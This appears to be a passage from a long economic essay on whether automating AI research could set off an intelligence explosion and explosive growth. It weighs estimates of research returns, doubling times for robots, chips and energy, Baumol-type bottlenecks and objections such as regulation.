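| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 89% |
| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 87% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 72% |
| AI efficiency, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 96% |

Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1. It comes from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gives central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields. Chan and colleagues rely on this work to calculate that, if r stayed at those levels and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation.

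Several other constraints could slow or prevent an explosion. Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI workers. Chan and colleagues conclude that fixed hardware would prevent an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. No published data settle whether experiments must grow this way. Training a leading model can take three months or more. After 2028, text from the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress, although AI can produce some of its own training data in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers.

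The number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time is also limited. The estimates of r assume that another doubling of the workforce always speeds up research by the same proportion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that wants to build robots more efficiently. However many engineers it hires, it cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, install them and test the results before starting the next round. Better simulators would let more of this work happen at once, but somebody has to develop them first. If such tools improve more slowly than the workforce grows, the explosion is slower. If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, AI research might become much faster without continuing to accelerate, even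 with r above 1. Trammell thinks research has seldom run into this limit because the number of researchers has never exploded, so historical estimates of r can reveal little about it.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

AI does not yet do all AI research, so the return to research, r, cannot show by itself whether progress has begun to sustain its own acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the present mixture of human and AI work by multiplying three quantities. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. The first quantity is r, which the paper puts at about 1 because both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. The second is the gain in research productivity from a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.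 The third is the number of points that better algorithms add to the index for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of efficiency, which is about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each point must therefore make research at least about 15% more productive.

The best available estimate is that each point gained by Anthropic's models raised its engineers' productivity by about 9%. The models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI contributed nothing to the engineers' productivity at the start, and use a survey in which the engineers estimated that it had made them four times as productive. They believe that this is very likely an overestimate, and meeting the 15% threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey,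 each point raised productivity by only about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

The calculation averages over more than a year, during which AI went from completing lines of code to carrying out whole tasks. The latest few points may have been worth much more than the first few, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. Their result also doesn't contradict the estimates of r above 1, because those concern what would happen after full automation. A company could be well below the threshold while people still did part of the work and exceed it once AI took over the rest.

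Tadepalli tries to account for that transition. Ordinary models count researchers in interchangeable units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace a star researcher. He instead treats research as a set of different tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing capacity can do on them. Progress needs both, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people delay the whole project, and if only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks.

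Tadepalli finds that capability has been improving about 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires, and efficiency only 1.07 times as fast. He bases the capability estimate on METR's time horizons and the distribution of human completion times for its tasks. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. Naam's finding that horizons grow more slowly in real work casts doubt on the capability estimate, but horizons in real research would have to grow less than a third as fast as on METR's tasks before capability became the obstacle. The margin for efficiency is much smaller. When Tadepalli varied all his inputs over their plausible ranges, efficiency and capability both improved fast enough for an explosion in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The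 model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training. Better measurements of efficiency would reduce the uncertainty more than better measurements of all the other inputs combined.

An acceleration could also take several forms. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines the "generation time", which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If the first round of improvement took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. If every round took at least some fixed time, total improvement in any period would be finite, however large each step was. Ord considers such a minimum very likely, because even a very capable AI must wait for training runs or new equipment. He expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the rounds, then continue at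 a fast but steady rate, and finally level off as software approaches some limit. Growth would then never become infinite, as it does in simpler models, but it could still be very rapid. If each round took three months and doubled efficiency, software would become 16 times as efficient every year.

### What AI companies report about automated research

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and OpenAI says it uses AI in practically every part of the company. Cunningham and colleagues report that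 Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At OpenAI, the share of research computing capacity used to run AI coders grew 100-fold in six months.

These figures measure activity more than progress. If AI did the 26% instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining 74%, research would be about 35% faster. By the same reasoning, a company in which AI did 80% of the work would be at most five times as fast, and writing code is only part of research. AI also helps with the work that people still do, so the true gain could be larger than 35%, but the 26% falls far short of explaining a fourfold gain. Counts of merged lines could also rise simply because AI writes longer programs.

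OpenAI's 100-fold increase is somewhat better evidence because it reflects how the company chose to use scarce chips, although OpenAI has not published the starting share. Anthropic's 26% is based on a list of 378 kinds of task, weighted by the time staff spend on them, but Tadepalli could not use the figure because the company has published neither the list nor the individual ratings. METR's assessment at Anthropic is the main outside check, though it is heavily redacted. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how their research spending is divided between staff, experiments and AI workers, so that outsiders could properly estimate the returns to research.

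### From better software to more output

Even a strong software loop would not necessarily speed up the whole economy. AI might become very good at making other AI more efficient, a task with clear and quick measures of success, while improving slowly at managing people or designing medical trials. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also point out that efficiency gains can stop early. If half of a model's computation came from a process AI could not improve, eliminating the other half would only double overall efficiency. Jones (2025) argues that the effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them and how much the remaining tasks slow the rest, so cancer treatment might benefit much less than software design.

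A temporary acceleration could still matter a great deal for growth, because it would make each AI worker cheaper. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a tenfold gain in the work done per chip cuts the saving rate needed for explosive growth by 80%. In the demanding case, where chips cost $30,000 and last five years, the required rate would fall from 54% to about 11%. This assumes that AI can replace people in all the work the economy needs, including physical work. If it can, the software loop need not run for long before ordinary investment can drive explosive growth.

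Investment also enables two hardware loops. AI can design better chips, and its output can pay for more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips is also the slowest loop, because every additional chip needs a factory to make it and electricity to run it.

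## How fast factories, robots and power plants could multiply

A chip factory depends on machines, steel and electricity from other factories and power plants. Shulman's third premise is that this whole system could copy itself in well under a year. Its doubling time is how long it takes to produce a second set of everything in it, including the machines used to make other machines.

The slowest-growing essential component limits how fast the whole system can grow. If robots doubled every six months and power plants every two years, then after two years there would be 16 times as many robots but only twice as much electricity, and most of the robots would stand idle. Moving resources from robots to power plants helps if power plants multiply slowly because they are expensive, but much less if each one takes a long time to build.

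### Testing Shulman's benchmarks

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman points to living things as evidence that physics allows complicated moving machines to copy themselves quickly. Duckweed, a small floating plant, doubles in a couple of days on sunlight. Fruit flies have bodies, senses and tiny nervous systems, yet they can multiply a hundredfold within weeks, which takes fewer than seven doublings.

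Wiblin objects that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, and that human populations grow by at most about 4% a year. Shulman answers that wild animals spend much of their energy finding food and people need years of learning, whereas a trained AI can be copied immediately. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that evolution cannot produce organisms that sacrifice a lot in the short term to build infrastructure that would speed up reproduction later. These are good reasons not to treat biological growth rates as an upper limit. But a chip factory depends on a long chain of specialised suppliers, whereas duckweed takes everything it needs from the surrounding water and air, so the comparison doesn't show how soon engineers could match duckweed's growth.

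Shulman also uses payback times as benchmarks. An H100 chip that cost $30,000 and did work worth $100 an hour would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. That price excludes the server, the building and the cooling. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of technical posts, puts the full cost of a newer eight-chip server at about $425,000, or $53,000 per chip, which each chip would earn back in 22 days at the same rate. Both payback times assume that one chip can replace one expert and that expert work still sells for $100 an hour once millions of chips are doing it.

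The price of a chip also covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To double its plant and equipment out of one year's sales, it would have had to charge about 2.4 times as much. If the whole price of an H100 rose that much, the chip would still pay for itself in about a month if it earned $100 an hour. Shulman is right that buyers could afford a very fast expansion. However, TSMC's suppliers would have to double their capacity too, and higher prices do not make a chip factory quick to build.

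Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Shulman thinks that with good enough software one could replace several factory workers. Even a robot that did one person's job around the clock at $30 an hour would earn about $263,000 a year and pay for itself in 10 to 20 weeks. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) similarly estimates that a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost about $30,000 and pay for itself in six weeks. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, but Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the current price of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. A $200,000 robot would take nine months to pay for itself.

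*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls growth funded only by robots' own earnings a soft lower bound, because outside investors would also rush to buy robots. Growth would then depend on how fast factories could build robots, which payback times do not measure.

### Why payback understates doubling time

Energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. Shulman says it is already under a year for the leading solar cells, and about two-thirds of a year in equatorial deserts for the types that take the least energy to make. If all the panels' output went into making more panels, a payback time of T years would allow a doubling every 0.69 × T years, or about five and a half months in the desert. But panels also have to power chips, robots and mines. If only a fifth of the electricity went into new panels, doubling in the desert would take 2.3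 years.

The factories that make the panels have to multiply as well. Suppose panels repay their energy in one year, a tenth of that energy went into building the factory, and the factory lasts ten years. A tenth sounds small, but over ten years it adds up to all the electricity that one year's output of panels generates in a year. If panels and factories both grow at a rate g and wear is ignored, the energy balance for each unit of electricity produced is:

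0.9g + g² = 1

The first term is the energy that goes into new panels, and the second is the energy for new factories. The solution is g = 0.65 a year, or a doubling every 13 months. Using the one-year payback alone would give a doubling every eight months. Growth would be slower still if the calculation included the machines that equip the factories and the factories that make those machines.

Shulman concedes that rapid expansion worsens the payback, but still expects technology to bring the doubling time for energy down to about a month. That would require a payback time of about six weeks, even if all the panels' energy went into making more panels. He notes that solar panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now. But prices can fall for many reasons, and the energy needed to make a panel has a physical minimum. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes that minimum as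 the mass of material a panel needs, multiplied by the energy it takes to produce each kilogram.

### Counting the whole supply chain

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tries to account for the whole supply chain. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and records of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The most recent detailed tables for the United States cover about 400 industries in 2017. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all workers and that production methods stay the same. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann.

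The table gives doubling times in months, converted from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row adds a constraint to those in the rows above.

| Constraint added | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock shifts, normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Poorer ores, replacing fossil fuels | 16 | 12 | 7 |
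| Delays in building and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. Only the slowest case, at about 26% a year, is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. But he measures physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP, which might grow at a very different rate because prices would change so much.

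In Binder's series, if robots cost ten times as much and AI workers need ten times as much computing power, the doubling time lengthens from 15 months to 25 at today's operating hours. That is still fast, but the cost of AI workers matters more than Binder suggests when he says that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference.

The doubling time also depends on the source of electricity. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage replaced fossil fuels, the doubling time with round-the-clock shifts would rise from 11 months to about 18, not counting construction delays. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objects that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agrees. An economy without fossil fuels would therefore either grow more slowly than this or use nuclear power, for which the corresponding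 figure is about 17 months.

Other changes could speed growth up. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and if the economy doubles every year, a cheaper machine that wears out in a few years may be the better choice. Cheap labour would also make some old methods attractive again. A steel mill built to 1947 designs uses more workers but less machinery per tonne than a modern one, so an economy with many robot workers could build such mills faster. With these changes, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling, before allowing for consumption. This is less certain than the one-year figure because the estimates of how far engineers could simplify each type of equipment came from Anthropic's Claude, not from measurements.

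### From human hands to robot factories

These doubling times apply to an economy that already consists mostly of machine makers, mines and power plants. Today's economy mainly makes consumer goods and services, and Binder puts robot production at near zero. If AI that could do all cognitive work arrived now, it would at first have to rely on people for physical work.

In this phase, Shulman says, people would act as hands for AI. The AI would see and hear through a worker's phone and explain each step, so somebody with no training could help install equipment in a chip factory. He thinks a shortage of skills, rather than of people, is one of the main obstacles when companies such as TSMC expand quickly. AI direction would remove much of that obstacle, and output could rise a good deal before robots became common. This growth would reach its limit when everyone able to do physical work was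 doing it. Binder also expects that more people might work in factories during the boom.

Robots would join industrial production gradually. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes robots that assist human-run industry from robots that produce enough new robots to replace those that wear out. Before robots can replace themselves at that rate, they can matter a great deal to the economy, but their numbers depend on factories run by people. Once they can, the robot population sustains itself, though it may still level off if other constraints tighten as it grows.

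*The AI Industrial Explosion* models the fastest route from today's economy to one built for growth, with consumption held at its current level. Machinery and metals production double within months because they start so small. Machinery makes up 1% of output today and would make up about 17% in a rapidly growing economy. Electricity is the slowest of the key industries to grow because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output. If half of output is invested and new capital takes half a year to come into use, electricity production doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

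The model assumes a planner who puts every resource where it speeds growth most, whereas real investors would make mistakes. But a slow start delays growth fairly little. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of GDP in automated industry doubles total output in about five years, and investing 0.1% doubles it in about 12. Once the automated part of the economy can reproduce itself, its own growth soon matters more than the initial investment.

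Estimates of robot production are broadly consistent with this. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Epoch AI studied the supply chains for humanoid parts in 2025 and found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. For established kinds of robot, Epoch found doubling times of 10 to 16 months. Binder's model passes 20 million robots after about four years of round-the-clock production and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. The two estimates use different methods, but both assume that demand is already enormous, which requires robots that can do the work.

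In Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE* (2025), investment in chips and AI research leads to the automation of more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. The model includes adjustment costs, which make each additional machine more expensive when firms try to install many at once. Users can change these costs and see how growth responds. But GATE does not distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones, so it cannot show how long the economy would have AI that thinks well but too few robots to act on its decisions.

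### Where capacity is short today

Advanced chips are the most disputed part of Binder's estimate. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argues that chip production could be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year, because it is extremely complex and its equipment takes a long time to arrive. He also expects chips to limit AI soon, before money or energy does. Another commenter cites computer memory as a good example of such a shortage. Binder replies that chip-making is a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, so spending more on it could make up for the delays. He admits he has not examined the question in detail and that his tables might hide a shortage within a larger industry.

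Binder's reply is convincing about cost but less so about time, since a small industry can still delay all the others if no amount of money makes it expand faster. Another commenter suggests reducing such delays by making more chips with older equipment and relying less on the newest lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and come only from the Dutch company ASML. Such chips would use more energy for the same work.

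Companies expand production at today's rates partly by choice. Shulman notes that TSMC earned about 6% of its revenue from AI chips in 2023 and expected this share to reach the teens within five years, a forecast he considered too low. A chip company that builds too much can be left with idle factories and thousands of workers it doesn't need, so it expands cautiously. It could expand faster if it were certain of demand. Shulman says some makers of complex products have grown by 30% to 50% a year for many years, which means doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years. Doubling every year would be faster than that, but not by much.

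Construction could also be much faster. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla finished its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. *The AI Industrial Explosion* expects robot crews working day and night to build a factory in three to six months. Chip factories take longer than most because engineers must also install the equipment and tune it until it produces enough working chips. The fastest estimates assume no wait for permits.

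Anyone connecting a new data centre or factory to the grid needs transformers, which convert electricity from one voltage to another. Manufacturers can make a large one in about three months, but customers wait years because so many orders are ahead of theirs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves these queues out of its growth rates, on the grounds that they reflect a shortage of factories and not the time it takes to make the product. This is reasonable for an economy that has already built enough factories, but in the first few years buyers would still have to wait.

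A Scientific American article that calls for slowing data-centre construction puts the electricity use of American data centres at 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 21 gigawatts. Binder assumes that a robot draws about one kilowatt, so 100 million robots would need about 100 gigawatts, nearly five times as much, not counting the factories they work in. This is why electricity limits the speed of growth in his model, even though robots and chips are cheap.

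### Processes that take a fixed time

Adding workers cannot speed up some steps in production. Precast concrete takes about two weeks to cure, and the heat-resistant linings of furnaces also have to cure before use. Crystals take time to grow. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory while machines build up its circuits layer by layer. Shulman considers these delays a legitimate objection to the idea of very fast growth, but says they matter only once the rest of the economy is growing fast enough for them to hold it back.

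A simple formula shows how much. Let a be the growth rate if new capital came into use immediately, and L the delay in years. Growth then settles at the rate g that satisfies:

g = a × e^(−gL)

A delay takes away a larger share of potential growth when the economy could otherwise grow faster. If a is 1, the economy doubles every eight months without a delay and every 20 months with a two-year delay. If better technology makes capital ten times as productive, the economy doubles every 25 days without a delay, but still takes more than seven months with the two-year delay.

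The same effect applies to chips, which take 90 days to make. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows by about 19% in that time, and factories can allow for that by starting slightly more chips. If the economy doubled every month, it would be eight times as large by the end of those 90 days. Factories would then have to start eight chips for every one they completed, and pay for all the unfinished ones.

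Shulman replies that manufacturers can run many slow processes side by side or replace them with quicker ones. If a crystal takes too long to grow, engineers can look for another material. Researchers can run thousands of chemistry experiments at once and replace others with simulations. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has begun to replace experiments in biology. Shulman says he has not found a process that would prevent fast growth, and he invites suggestions.

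But growing a thousand crystals at once does not make any of them ready sooner. Running processes in parallel produces more but leaves L in the formula unchanged. Only a faster process reduces L, and finding one may take slow experiments. Shulman's reply is weakest where each result determines the next test, as in Trammell's example of the robot factory. It also fails where the answer takes decades to observe. Shulman concedes this for the development of the human brain over 80 years, and the same applies to whether a new alloy will survive decades of use, although accelerated tests can give some warning.

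An economy that doubled every year with existing methods would need few such experiments, and its delays would be short compared with its doubling time. The objection therefore only slightly weakens Binder's one-year estimate. It is much stronger against Shulman's hope of a one-month doubling time for energy, which depends on technology that engineers would first have to invent, test and build into factories.

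## Bottlenecks, and what the economic data show so far

An industrial system that could double every year would still depend on whatever AI and robots could not do. Shulman's fourth premise is that no such bottleneck stops growth early. Economists who doubt explosive growth mostly dispute this premise. They start by observing that once a product becomes very cheap to make, reducing its cost further adds little to total output.

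### The Baumol effect

American farming shows the pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that farming's total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by 3.3% a year between 1950 and 2021. Over that period, the output from the same labour and capital rose about tenfold, compared with about 2.4 times in private business as a whole. But people did not want ten times as much food. Food became cheaper, farms needed fewer workers, and people moved from farm work to jobs in shops, schools and hospitals. Farming is now such a small part of the economy that another tenfold gain would raise total output only slightly.

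A teacher today cannot teach many more children than one could in 1950, but schools must pay enough to keep teachers from leaving for industries where productivity has grown. Teaching therefore gets more expensive relative to food or television sets and takes a larger share of spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Over time, growth depends less on industries that improve quickly and more on those that improve slowly.

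Some work stays expensive even though machines may already be able to do it. Samuel Hammond points out in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that machines can pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington earns $17.47 an hour plus tips, compared with an average wage of $2 to $3 in India. Customers in a rich city can afford to pay for a person, and other employers there compete for the same workers.

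Computers have followed the same pattern as farming. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. AI could likewise do an enormous amount of thinking and still account for a small share of national income.

### How much a bottleneck can hold back

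Suppose that the economy consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and that AI takes over a share a of them (measured by their share of national income) and does them in unlimited quantity. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, total output Y follows from:

1/Y = a/M + (1 − a)/H

M is the output of the tasks that machines take over, and H is the output of the tasks left to people. M, H and Y all start at 1. As M grows without limit, a/M shrinks to zero and Y approaches 1/(1 − a). At most, output can double if AI takes over 50% of tasks, or rise tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%.

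That limit assumes people who lose their old tasks do not help with the remaining ones. Erdil and Besiroglu assume instead that everyone moves and works equally well in the new job. If AI took over 90% of tasks, each remaining task would have ten times as many workers, H would rise tenfold, and output could rise a hundredfold. The real effect is probably between the two, because an accountant could become a care assistant fairly soon but not a surgeon.

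For any elasticity σ below 1, output can grow by a factor of at most (1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ)) if displaced workers stay idle, and at most (1/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − σ)) if they all move. Each cell in the table gives the lower number for idle workers and the higher number for workers who move.

| Elasticity of substitution | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 to 2.7 times | 2.7 to 27 times | 7 to 720 times |
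| 0.5 | 2 to 4 times | 10 to 100 times | 100 to 10,000 times |
| 0.7 | 5 to 10 times | 215 to 2,150 times | 46,000 to 4.6 million times |

The numbers in the bottom right show only that the bottleneck has stopped mattering, since land or energy would run short long before the economy reached them. But the spread within each column is a serious problem for forecasting growth, because economists disagree about the elasticity over this same range. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which is also the average in a large review of estimates for capital and labour. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. All these estimates come from economies in which people did most of the work, and the elasticity might be different if people did only a tenth of it.

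Even if a bottleneck caps output, growth can be very fast on the way to that cap if AI takes over the other tasks quickly. A tenfold rise in output over ten years is growth of about 26% a year. Adding the 3% by which the world economy already grows brings this to about 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth. Spread over 30 years, the same tenfold rise is 8% a year.

The burst of growth would come late. If the elasticity is 0.5 and displaced workers stay idle, automating the first 1% of tasks adds 1% to output. Going from 50% to 51% adds 2%, going from 90% to 91% adds 11%, and going from 98% to 99% doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore argue that even a steady pace of automation would end in very fast growth, provided AI eventually automates the last tasks.

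### Weak links in the past and the future

Jones and Tonetti call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and try to measure their effect on growth. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American businesses had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. On this account, growth came mostly from automating more tasks, and further improvement at tasks already automated soon added little.

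The weakest part of this work is its measure of automation, which comes from asking ChatGPT what share of tasks machines did in each period. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated minimum advantage of machines over people in private business almost disappears. The paper also carries a warning that its numbers may change.

Jones and Tonetti then estimate what unlimited AI would add to output. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so an unlimited supply of it would add about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, the gain is 18% with an elasticity of 0.3 and 50% with an elasticity of 0.5. This is a useful estimate of what AI would add without robots, but it assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs, did them equally well and shared the existing equipment, the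 gains would be about 48% with an elasticity of 0.3 and 100% with an elasticity of 0.5. The estimate also leaves out the inventions that the extra cognitive work would produce, and Shulman expects much of the growth to come from those.

Their simulations of the coming decades do include invention. If automation continues at its past pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060. The very long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. If people always do 5% of tasks, the elasticity is 0.3 and displaced workers stay idle, unlimited automation of the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then settle at the rate at which people get better at their own work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5%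 a year.

### Nine objections to explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu estimate how likely growth is to run at ten times its past rate for at least a decade if AI can do most or all of the tasks people do. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, puts the chance at 10% to 20%, and Besiroglu puts it at 65%.

Clancy's main argument is that a century of automating tasks has not sped up growth. Suppose inventing something takes many steps, all of them necessary. Each year machines take over 1% of the steps, which frees 1% of the researchers to help with the rest. But ideas get harder to find, so each step takes 1% more work each year. The two changes cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. Growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up a great deal or covers every step.

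Besiroglu accepts this and expects both. Earlier machines each took over a small part of production, and factories had to reorganise around them, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. Developers can also add computing power much faster than anyone can train engineers. Clancy answers that AI developers had increased their computing power enormously over the previous decade, but economic growth had not picked up.

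Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review covers nine objections, and they judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. The last column of the table adds whether someone who accepts that AI can do all human cognitive work can still raise the objection.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Survives the supposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Yes |
| Inputs nobody can accumulate, such as land | Unlikely | Yes |
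| Slow automation | Unlikely | Only for physical work |
| AI that does not reliably do what people want | Unlikely | Partly |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | Yes |
| Growth that statistics miss | Unlikely | Yes, but it concerns measurement only |
| Preference for human-made goods and services | Very unlikely | Yes |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | Very unlikely | No |
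| Physical limits | Very unlikely | Yes, but only much later |

If AI can do human cognitive work, earlier technologies are a poor guide, because none of them replaced labour in general. The objection that AI will be unreliable denies this supposition if it means that AI will need constant supervision, since such an AI has not replaced its supervisor. But people might also refuse to hand decisions to an AI that was fully capable of making them. If they kept 25% of tasks for this reason and the elasticity were one third, output could rise at most eightfold, even if all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. Over 20 years that would be 11% a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that such numbers could well prevent explosive growth.

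### Tasks that AI or robots might not do

Many economists doubt that AI will cover all cognitive work. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers multiply and invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking as the last bottleneck, because even if AI carries out 99% of the work, human oversight of the rest limits growth. But if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output could rise a hundredfold before reaching that limit, which leaves room for a long period of fast growth.

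Choosing hypotheses and checking results are cognitive tasks, so these objections contradict the assumption that AI can do human cognitive work. They could still be correct, and they fit the AI agents of late 2026 quite well.

Clancy argues that many jobs leave no written record for an AI to learn from, so it might have to learn them on the job, at the pace of a human apprentice. That would delay automation in many trades, but the delay would mostly be a one-off, because a firm could copy the trained AI as often as it liked, whereas each human apprentice has to be trained separately.

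The supposition covers only cognitive work, so robots could still be lacking. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is named partly after the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or folding clothes, are often the hardest for machines. In its model, people can keep some physical work while computing power is limited and automation is expensive. If computing power becomes unlimited, they keep it only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price. The paper assumes that such tasks exist but doesn't identify them. Expensive robots would delay growth, but it would be capped permanently only if robots could never do some essential task. Binder's estimates suggest that industry could build robots in large numbers within a decade of their becoming clever enough to be useful.

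Besiroglu adds that investors would concentrate on whatever was holding growth back, since its price would be highest. Clancy replies that this has always been true. Wages have risen for a century and firms have spent more and more on research into replacing workers, yet the growth rate has stayed the same. His reply is strong if AI automates only some cognitive work but weaker if AI can do all of it, because the earlier research depended on a limited supply of human researchers.

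### Tastes, laws and the wish to slow down

People sometimes want a human even when a machine is better. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, but audiences still watch grandmasters play. Therapy, teaching and live music may be similar. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of today's tasks and that consumers' elasticity of substitution is about 0.7. Under those assumptions, output could rise a thousandfold or more. With 25% of tasks and an elasticity of one third, it could rise at most eightfold.

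Hammond takes the argument about consumers further. Producers need buyers, and buyers have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. The comedian Jay Leno owns far more cars than he can drive, and Hammond thinks Leno values time with friends at least as much as time on the racetrack. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Hammond may well be right about where growth ends, but his argument is less convincing for the decades before that, because governments and firms can also buy research, power stations and weapons. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could all grow explosively even if human tastes held back GDP.

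Regulation is a more serious obstacle. Erdil and Besiroglu write that governments could limit very large training runs, ban AI in places such as courts and hospitals, or use copyright rules to keep data out of training. They doubt that any of these restrictions would last for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be so large. They cite England, which tried from the 1780s to keep its new textile machines and the workers who understood them from leaving the country. Smugglers took out both, and Parliament gave up in the 1840s.

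But England was trying to stop foreigners from using its technology, which is much harder than stopping a domestic hospital from replacing its doctors with AI. Besiroglu estimates that training costs fall by about 60% a year, so within ten years hobbyists could train models that only the largest companies can train today. This makes limits on training hard to enforce, but it doesn't help a company that needs a medical licence, planning permission or approval for a new drug. Clancy expects governments to revise such rules eventually, though slowly and against resistance from the professions and firms that benefit from them.

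The better reason to doubt that regulation would stop growth everywhere is that countries would make different choices. Suppose countries with a quarter of world output allow AI and grow by 40% a year, while the rest don't and grow by 2%. World growth is then 11.5% in the first year. After seven years, the countries that allow AI produce three-quarters of the world's output, and world growth passes 30%. Regulation can prevent explosive growth permanently only if nearly every large economy adopts it, or if something else limits growth in the countries that allow AI.

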